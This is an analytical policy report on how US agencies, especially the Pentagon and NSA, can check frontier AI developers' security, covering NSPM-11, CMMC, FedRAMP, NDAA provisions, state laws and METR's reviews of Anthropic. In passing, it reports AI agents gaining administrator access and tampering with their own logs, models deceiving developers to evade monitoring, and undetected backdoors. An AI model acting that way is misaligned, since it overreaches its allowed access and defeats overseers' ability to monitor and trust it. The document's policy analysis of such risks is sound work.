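There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since publishing it would show adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous and let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the classified process but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money,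 act as independent assessors. This would make judgments about models more reliable, but the assessors would still be examining what a model can do, so they could miss a developer's careless security.

The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that participating companies could face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. Officials with a month's access and some technical knowledge would probably ask such questions, but the order gives them no power to insist on answers.

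The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. Such pressure can hold back a release or get a company to sign an agreement, but it's a poor way to find out whether the company's access logs are accurate.

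### NSPM-11 and its deadlines

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on how defence and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces NSM-25 and has four "pillars":

- **Adoption** means getting the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation** means adjusting commercial and open-source AI to the mission, and building it in-house where commercial products won't do.
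- **Assurance** means making sure that AI systems work as they should and stay under control, and includes limits on a vendor's power to change or switch off its model.
- **Accountability** means that commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use, including respect for civil liberties and privacy.

Assurance is the pillar most relevant to developers. It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability is a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary.

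Both definitions describe properties of a system in use, which an agency can test for, for example by practising cutting the model off when it misbehaves. But a system could meet the definition that says "under given conditions" and still contain a backdoor that the tests never trigger, and neither definition covers theft of the weights.

The memorandum defines AI security more broadly, to cover protection of the whole "AI technology stack", from chips and data to the models themselves, "from design through deployment". Design and training happen at the developer, so on paper the definition includes the developer's own security, but it doesn't settle what anyone has to do about it.

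US policy has tried to see inside AI developers partly through partnerships. Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The government may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, strengthen data-centre security and run joint red-team exercises. It may also provide technical support similar to what defence manufacturers receive.

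A joint red-team exercise comes closest to verification. If NSA specialists try to reach a developer's weights and succeed, they learn something they couldn't have learned from a questionnaire. Help with vetting could also uncover an employee's hidden connection to a foreign intelligence service. But a developer with something to hide could decline to take part, and a company that agrees presumably has a say in what the exercise covers. The memorandum sets no standard for the company to meet and doesn't provide for sharing the results with the agencies that buy the company's models.

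The partnerships were one of eleven tasks with a deadline. The 90-day tasks were due on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day tasks on 3 October.

| Due | Task | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | The military's own weapons |
| 3 September | Issue a policy on AI in national security systems (those for intelligence, military command and classified work) | Agencies' own use |
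| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not public |
| 3 September | Draw up a plan for computing power, including an AI test range | Computing and system tests |
| 3 October | Revise purchasing so that agencies get new models quickly from several vendors | Speed and choice |
| 3 October | Develop security partnerships with willing companies | Developers' security, through help |
| 3 October | Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | Sharing within government |
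| 3 October | Start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Staffing |
| 3 October | Create and run an AI curriculum | Training |
| 3 October | Write a risk and assurance strategy with baseline security practices | Agencies, and perhaps their suppliers |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing and verification | Models and systems |

The baseline security practices are for the "national security enterprise", which the memorandum defines as the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Private companies that train models aren't part of it, so the practices don't bind them. Agencies could still write the practices into their contracts, and this may turn out to be the most important item on the list, depending on the wording and on whether the contracts let anyone visit the developer to check.

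It is hard to say how much of this the agencies delivered on time. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the new weapons directive was due by early September, and no new version seems to have become public since. The annex is classified, and White House officials review the assurance strategy and the testing methods before publication, so the lack of public information about them is weak evidence that anyone missed a deadline. Of the eleven, the partnerships have the clearest public sign of progress, and it came two months after the deadline.

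### The NSA's announcement of December 2026

On 8 December the NSA said it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services, which were "actively targeting their models, research, and people". It said the work would let companies develop the technology securely and "at full speed with confidence" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement didn't name the companies, describe any inspection or test of their security, or mention any requirement for them to report break-ins.

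The NSA was probably responding to a Reuters report from two days earlier, which said that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on research into cryptography, the mathematics behind codes, and that AI companies had paused work in the field under pressure from the NSA. The agency denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology". It didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

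Two proposed rules that the NSA was reportedly weighing as of 8 December would involve the government more deeply in AI developers than anything since the 2023 order. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, says one would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and the other would require that the NSA see significant code-breaking results first. Because a clearance involves a government background investigation, the first rule would be a real outside check on some of a developer's staff. But it would cover one narrow field, so an engineer with access to the weights but no part in code-breaking research might not need a clearance.

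### Arguments over the new approach

The administration argues that speed and security go together. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 presents the memorandum as a way to give soldiers and intelligence staff the most advanced and reliable systems while ensuring responsible use. In the memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and left agencies dependent on single vendors.

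Voluntary testing has produced better evidence about AI models than the reporting duty in Biden's order asked for. The order had companies report the results of their own red-team tests, while the CAISI agreements let government testers run their own tests on the model, often without its safeguards. A company is also more likely to hand over its most dangerous unreleased model to a partner than to a regulator it expects to fight in court. The administration's documents don't quite spell out this case for cooperation. However, the first agreements date from Biden's time, when the government had both voluntary testing and the reporting duty. The reporting duty was better for learning about security practices, since nothing public has replaced the requirement that companies report how they protect their model weights.

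EPIC, a privacy group, argues that NSPM-11 drops the concrete protections of NSM-25's framework and pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. It also objects that the memorandum refers to the rights of American citizens, although constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States as well. EPIC wrote this four days after Trump signed the memorandum, when the policy on AI in national security systems was still almost three months from its deadline, so that policy may since have addressed some of these objections. EPIC's criticism is about how agencies use AI, and an agency could address all of it without learning anything about its supplier's security.

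Two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz, are more favourable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He likes the emphasis on human responsibility but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out, and he wants Congress to keep watching. His doubt applies to secret testing too, because if the White House won't publish the framework, outsiders have to trust the same officials to have written a good one.

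Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum is a reasonable response to the government's dependence on models it didn't build and can't reproduce. He says Biden sent testing through NIST, a civilian body, while Trump has brought it in-house and made assurance a contract term. This somewhat overstates the change, because CAISI is still part of NIST and signed three of its agreements a month before the memorandum. Nguyen also warns that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it", and he wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and write the main elements into law.

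He lists benchmarks, standard test methods, a test range, and the people and computers to run them. These would all help an agency check whether its model summarises port reports accurately, but the agency would still have to ask the developer to find out who can copy the model's weights.

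## What must an AI developer show before the Pentagon uses its model?

A developer mainly has to show that it protects the government's data and that the servers running its model are secure. The current rules rarely cover the machines it trained the model on or its other copies of the weights. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security rules that would cover both, but a year later the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a draft.

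Before the port analyst can use a developer's model, the developer needs a contract with the Pentagon. Then the model needs an approved place to run, and an official has to agree to switch it on.

### The contract

The Pentagon has to know who made the model. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, part of the annual series of laws in which Congress sets defence policy, bans the Pentagon from buying or using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers, for example for research. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects that suppliers will have to certify that they comply. Because the ban is based on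 who made the model, an American developer should pass easily even if a foreign spy has a copy of its weights.

The contract also brings in rules about the developer's own computers. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking whether contractors protect the government information they hold. It has three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses, as designed |
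|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information that isn't for the public | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 requirements from a NIST standard, SP 800-171 | The contractor or, for more sensitive work, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that the most skilled attackers want | The same 110 and 24 more | A Pentagon team, every three years |

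At level 2 a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the score can fall well below zero. A contractor that doesn't require a second proof of identity at login, for instance, loses up to five points. The contractor posts its score in a Pentagon database, and a senior manager affirms every year that the company still complies.

Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025. Outside firms were due to start assessing level 2 contractors a year later, with level 3 certification to follow in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. But the Pentagon suspended both stages on 13 July 2026. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II*, explain that contracting officers must now remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations "as soon as practicable" and from existing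 contracts by the next option or routine modification. Self-assessments remain, along with what the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) calls "select government-led assessments".

The department justified the suspension by saying that the cost of compliance was driving small, innovative companies out of defence work. That is a poor reason to excuse Google or OpenAI, which can afford an assessor, but the suspension made no exception for large companies.

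Self-assessment is weak evidence even when the contractor is honest. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that contractors doubted their own scores while those scores were at a record high. The False Claims Act discourages outright lies by letting the government sue contractors that knowingly mislead it. Egan and colleagues think the risk of a suit has grown now that the Pentagon relies mainly on self-assessment. But a company that sincerely overrates its defences isn't lying, and a lawsuit usually comes long after the Pentagon has relied on the score.

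Outside assessments may return in another form. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set up a task force to review the whole scheme within 60 days. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that it first met within days of the suspension. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that by September the department had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of them in favour of the pause. Davies wants the scheme to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time, which is a fair criticism, especially for AI developers, whose systems can change a great deal in three years. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, but the Pentagon doesn't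 seem to have set a new date for outside assessments.

Even when fully implemented, CMMC would probably not cover the systems used to train the port analyst's model. It covers systems that hold the government's information, but a developer usually trains its main model before the Pentagon has given it any, and the weights are normally the company's own property. If the developer later retrained the model on controlled Pentagon documents, CMMC would probably cover the machines used for the retraining.

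The duty to report break-ins has a similar limit. The Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), require contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects protected defence information or the systems that hold it. If a spy copied a model's weights from a research cluster that held no such information, the developer might not have to report it.

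### The cloud

If the analyst's office wanted to use the model in a government cloud, the cloud service would normally need approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The program is meant to let many agencies reuse one thorough assessment of a cloud company.

On the traditional route, the company describes its service and draws a line, called the authorisation boundary, around everything that handles or protects federal data. Inside that boundary it applies security controls from a NIST catalogue, more than 300 if loss of the data would do serious harm and more than 400 if the harm would be severe. An independent assessor, whom the company usually pays, reads the documents, interviews staff, scans the servers and tries to break in. Government officials review the findings. Afterwards the company must keep reporting scan results and unfixed weaknesses.

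FedRAMP has since changed its rules. In August, Waldron (2026), president of an association of government contractors, urged the Pentagon to align DFARS and CMMC with FedRAMP's 2026 Consolidated Rules. Evidently, a company that meets one scheme's requirements can't assume it meets the others'.

The Pentagon adds its own requirements. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's computing, reviews the FedRAMP evidence and the additional controls, then grants a provisional authorisation at one of the impact levels. IL2 is for public and other low-sensitivity data, IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, and IL5 is for the more sensitive kinds of that information. At IL5 the provider must separate the service more strictly from its non-government customers. The port analyst needs IL6, where the service runs on a secret network and its administrators need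 clearances.

The developer might not go through this process itself, because it can supply the model through a cloud company that already has approval. The assessors then mostly examine the cloud company.

Whichever company it is, the boundary limits what the assessors see. The copy of the weights that answers the analyst's questions is inside it, so they can check who can read or replace it. But a developer has other copies for its public service and its researchers, and these are normally outside the boundary because they don't handle federal data. If the government's version is the same model or close to it, a spy can steal whichever copy is easiest to reach, so guarding the one on the secret network doesn't help much.

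The research cluster where OpenAI's agents gained administrator access in July was probably outside any such boundary too, since OpenAI said the events didn't affect customer data. FedRAMP's controls include managing supplier risk, so a careful cloud company could ask a developer how it protects its training, but it would be relying on the developer's own account.

### The authorisation to operate

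Even after the cloud is approved, the command needs an authorisation to operate (ATO) before the analyst can use the model. In an ATO, a senior official formally accepts the risk of running a particular system. Here the system is the whole tool, including the model, the software around it, the analyst's login and the link to the stored reports.

The tool's owner rates how much harm a breach would do and picks controls to match. The approved cloud already provides some of these controls. Assessors test the rest and record the remaining weaknesses, and the owner must plan how to fix them. The official then approves the tool, approves it with conditions or refuses. An approval often lasts up to three years, with monitoring during that time.

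Of the existing checks, the ATO leaves the most room for questions about the developer, because the official can ask for anything that bears on the risk. A cautious official could refuse to sign until the developer explained who can change the weights. But this is not a standard requirement, and the official may be short of time. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 1521 of the 2026 act orders mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud services. The official may also have to decide whether a new version of the model is a big enough change to need another review. If the official decides it isn't, the analyst could be using a model that nobody at the command has tested.

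### Section 1513

Section 1513 of the 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, applies much more directly to the developer. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The Secretary must then amend DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, says it closes "a dangerous gap" in the protection of military AI.

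The framework applies to any AI system that the Pentagon acquires and to the components involved in developing and deploying it. The definition lists:

- source code
- model weights
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system
- the data used to develop it
- the software used to evaluate whether it is trustworthy.

Section 1513 would require a developer to protect its model weights against theft and alteration wherever it keeps them. This is a big change from CMMC and FedRAMP, which mostly protect such assets only where they share a system with government data.

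The duty falls on "covered entities", meaning organisations that develop, deploy, store or host this technology under a contract "or other agreement" with the department. The phrase "or other agreement" is useful because DFARS doesn't automatically govern some types of award, such as the prototype agreement OpenAI received in 2025.

Some developers could still avoid the new requirements. If a model reaches soldiers only inside another company's software, its developer may have no agreement with the Pentagon. Freshfields expects the requirements to extend deep into the supply chain, but the Pentagon would have to write the rules that way. An unreleased model is harder to cover because the Pentagon hasn't acquired it. It might count as a component if the developer used it to produce training data for a model the Pentagon bought. Otherwise, the developer could protect its most powerful internal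 model less than the one it sells, even though spies may want the internal model more.

The framework has to address poisoned data, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It also has to address insider threats, but the text refers to the workforce "of the Department of Defense", which doesn't include the developer's staff. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Pentagon can add them. Leaving them out would be odd, because they can reach the weights and most of the department's own workforce can't.

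The strictest requirements apply to the most capable models, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. Contractors would have to protect these models in a way "similar to" national security systems. Taken literally, this could mean closed networks and background checks for everyone who handles the weights. That would be very hard for a developer that serves the same weights to the public. The act softens the demand by requiring rules that are proportionate to the risk and, as far as practicable, narrowly tailored to what each contractor does. A company that only hosts a model, for example, wouldn't need controls meant for training one.

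### Security against delay

Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefits of reducing security risks. The department must consider the effect on itself and on American technological leadership, and compare competing requirements "in a transparent manner" where feasible.

The weighing clause gives the Secretary very little reason to reject a rule that two people must approve every export of the full weights. The rule might take researchers a few minutes each time, and it would make theft much harder for a lone insider. Cutting a research cluster off from the internet would stop more attacks, but it could slow hundreds of people every day, which gives the Secretary grounds to reject it.

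Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect that the Pentagon will favour speed. They cite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, which says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend, so someone could accept the second claim and still want strict rules against theft. But the memo generally favours speed, and the CMMC suspension six months later fits that preference.

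More basically, section 1513 doesn't settle who would check the contractors. It requires the Pentagon to build on existing frameworks, including CMMC, as far as feasible. Freshfields took this as a sign that CMMC was unlikely to be abandoned and would grow to cover AI. After the suspension, Egan and colleagues reported that officials hadn't ruled out cancelling CMMC. If the Pentagon added AI requirements to CMMC as it stands, developers would mostly assess their own protection of model weights.

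Under section 6601 of the same act, the NSA must write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. The guidance could give developers good technical advice, but it wouldn't by itself require them to follow that advice or let anyone inspect their defenses.

### Has the Pentagon carried out section 1513?

The Pentagon had to send the congressional defence committees an update on section 1513 by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act became law. No public copy seems to exist, but the Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the law doesn't require anyone to publish the update. In July, Basumallik and colleagues urged Congress to examine the update closely but didn't report its contents.

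There is also no public sign of a draft framework or a proposed change to DFARS. This is somewhat better evidence that the work is at an early stage, since the department normally publishes a proposed rule for comment before changing DFARS, and section 1513 requires it to seek help from industry and universities. A draft could still be circulating privately. NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, separately called for baseline security practices by 3 October, and officials may be working on the two together.

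Congress set no deadline for the framework, so the Pentagon isn't necessarily late with it. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the act requires only a plan with timelines, and that CMMC began with the NDAA for fiscal year 2020. Contractors didn't have to start assessing themselves under CMMC until almost six years after that act became law. At the same pace, the first AI developers would come under section 1513 in late 2031.

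### Sections 1533 and 1512

Section 1533 has firmer dates. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write a standard way of assessing the AI models the department uses, along with guidelines for models it is considering. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives the timetable:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The team |
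| 1 January 2027 | Lead organisations for different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | The assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | The team closes and another office takes over |

The Pentagon has to brief Congress within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps.

The framework will cover performance, testing, ethical principles and security, including compliance with FedRAMP. It must also include procedures for using other agencies' assessments, which could finally give the Pentagon's buyers a regular way to get CAISI's test results. The item most relevant to the developer is a requirement to document how the model was developed. The port analyst's command might learn from good documentation where the training data came from and which company prepared it. But the developer would write most of that documentation, and the section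 doesn't require anyone to visit the developer and check the documents against its records.

The January 2028 deadline applies only to "major" systems, meaning those that meet three conditions. The system must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. At least 500 people in the department must use it each year. It must also support military activities or the department's other functions. Systems that the department uses only for research, development or testing, and hasn't put into operation, don't count as major.

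GenAI.mil easily has enough users to qualify, but a tool for 40 analysts in a special access programme doesn't, even though its mistakes could put more lives at risk than mistakes in routine paperwork. Basumallik and colleagues make the same objection, and add that the act leaves unclear how far the framework applies to these smaller systems. The analysts' tool could qualify if the Pentagon counts a model and all the software that uses it as one system. If it counts each tool separately, commands could end up with dozens of unassessed tools.

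Basumallik and colleagues also doubt that the timetable can keep up with developers, who release new models many times a year. A system that goes into use today could run for a year before its assessment is due, and by then it may contain a different model. The Pentagon could solve this by repeating the assessment at each major update, since the section has the team decide how long validation should take and how thorough each assessment should be. Legislators are also considering speed, and the House Armed Services Committee's draft of next year's act includes a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models.

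Section 1512 deals with the Pentagon's own handling of AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had until 16 June 2026 to adopt a policy against threats such as tampering, theft of models through their interfaces and supply-chain attacks, and the policy must include auditing standards. A report to the armed services committees, due on 31 August, must identify gaps in the department's security and any further legal powers the department needs, so it would be a natural place for the Pentagon to ask for the right to inspect developers. The section does not require the Pentagon to publish the report.

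### What each rule covers

| Rule | Object examined | Who checks | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain foreign AI | Who made and owns the model | Probably the supplier, by certifying | Theft or sabotage at a permitted developer |
| CMMC | Contractors' systems that hold government information | The contractor, with some government assessments; outside firms suspended | Training machines and weights kept apart from that information |
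| FedRAMP | The cloud service inside its boundary | An independent assessor, then officials | Training, and copies of the weights outside the boundary |
| Impact levels | The same service, against stricter Pentagon requirements | The Defense Information Systems Agency | The same as under FedRAMP |
| Authorisation to operate | The complete tool on the command's network | Assessors and the authorising official | The developer's staff and training, unless the official asks |
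| Section 1512 | The Pentagon's own AI security | The Pentagon | Most of what happens at the developer |
| Section 1513, no public draft | Protection of weights, code, data and training methods | Not settled | Most unreleased models, and perhaps developers with no Pentagon agreement |
| Section 1533, framework due June 2027 | Performance, security and development documents of AI models | The Pentagon | Whether the documents are true, and perhaps systems with under 500 users |

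## How far can an agency rely on what developers publish?

An agency can put some trust in what a developer publishes about a model's behaviour, because it can repeat many of the tests. It has much less reason to trust the developer's claims about its own security, because the agency can't repeat those checks and the developer decides what to leave out. But the Pentagon's current rules rarely cover the machines where developers train their models, so the public documents are often the best information an agency has.

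### What developers publish

A system card comes out with a new model and describes what the developer tested before release, such as how often the model gives dangerous answers or obeys instructions hidden in a document. A safety framework states in advance which abilities the developer considers dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it makes a case for how dangerous its models are at a given date.

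If a system card reports that the model followed hidden instructions in 1% of attempts, the port analyst's command can plant instructions in its own port reports and count how often the model follows them. The command can't run a similar test on a statement that the company restricts access to its model weights, which could mean that ten people have access or a thousand.

A framework can also become outdated as the company changes. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automatically generated summary. The work may well continue, but a reader of the framework wouldn't know who was doing it.

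### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company with weak security complies if it describes that security accurately and does what it described.

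A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions in general terms where it can, and keep the full text for five years. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has these duties.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law is weak on theft, because stolen weights count as an incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, so the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents tampered with their own logs, would arguably qualify. The office may pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

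New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 treated theft of model weights as reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of their weights, and it allows redactions on similar grounds. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

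The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to secure their models as well as describe their security. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models (presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations) must give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains what that could mean. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to stating which attackers they aim to keep out, protecting unreleased weights, guarding against insiders and testing their defences. They also commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the removal of its weights, within five days of learning of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, while Meta refused to sign the Code.

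Under the Code, developers give the full documents to the European Commission's AI Office in confidence. They publish at most a summary, and can remove anything from it that would weaken their security or expose sensitive commercial information. EU officials may therefore be able to read more about how an American company protects its model weights than the Pentagon officials who buy the model.

The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers the models behind the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and an American agency can read whatever their developers publish under it. A system built only for a classified network probably falls outside the Act, and the changes its developer made for it might not appear in any public document. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

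### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a useful test of disclosure because METR, the nonprofit evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, also read the private version.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long and frank in places. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). An agency can give such admissions a lot of weight, since a company gains little by inventing them. But during those months, Anthropic could have sincerely published a reassuring account of its filters that was wrong.

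In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was moderately reassured, assuming Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". An outside reader has to make that assumption, though METR was able to test a small part of it.

It tested the part about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. This matters to an agency because a developer that improves its models faster will sooner replace the version the agency tested. Its unreleased models, which a spy would most like to steal, will also be further ahead of anything the agency has seen. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the public version, in which Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

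Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

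METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR suggested describing the speed-up as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

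The public wording is defensible because an estimate just below two is still less than two. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements probably wouldn't apply to it. But someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was more confident in its answer than it was.

### What METR could and couldn't show

METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

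Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure, a score combining many benchmarks, had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

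This took about 27 weeks of one person's work, mostly on a single quantity, and the answer was still very uncertain. An agency that wants someone to check a developer's whole security programme should expect to need more people and more time.

Readers also can't retrace METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledges that readers have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make the work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them, arguing that the details had commercial value and that rivals could use them to speed up their own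 research.

Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents could escape control inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those it noted. How much a company withholds seems to depend heavily on what the evaluator is asking about.

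The evaluator's right to publish matters too, and METR's terms with Anthropic have varied. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

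On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six of them now work in its offices and that the company can't veto what they publish. It can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A buyer should check an outside review for its terms on access, vetoes and redactions before reading the conclusions.

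METR has criticized some of what Anthropic gives it. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But in May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a real check because it has too few staff, close social ties to the people it assesses and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged the ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges wrote before the November assessment, which was more critical than one would expect from that argument. The point about authority still holds, since METR had access because Anthropic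 allowed it.

### Published, shared in confidence, or verified

People use "transparency" to mean several things, some far more useful to a buyer than others. Suppose a developer claims that nobody can export its model weights without a second person's approval.

In **public disclosure**, the developer publishes a claim and risks embarrassment or a fine if it turns out to be false. This costs the agency nothing, but the agency learns only what the developer is willing to tell its competitors and attackers as well.

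The developer could instead give the Pentagon its approval records under a promise of secrecy. **Disclosure in confidence** can be much more detailed, and the two versions of the August report suggest that it can also be more candid. But the developer still chooses which records to share. If one research cluster isn't connected to the approval system, the records won't include exports from that cluster, and the developer may not know they are missing.

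**Verified disclosure** requires someone outside the developer's control to test the claim. An inspector could try to export a file from several clusters with a single employee's login, or compare the approval records with network traffic the inspector had collected independently. A one-sentence public statement that the claim passed such a test might be worth more to the port analyst's command than a hundred pages from the developer.

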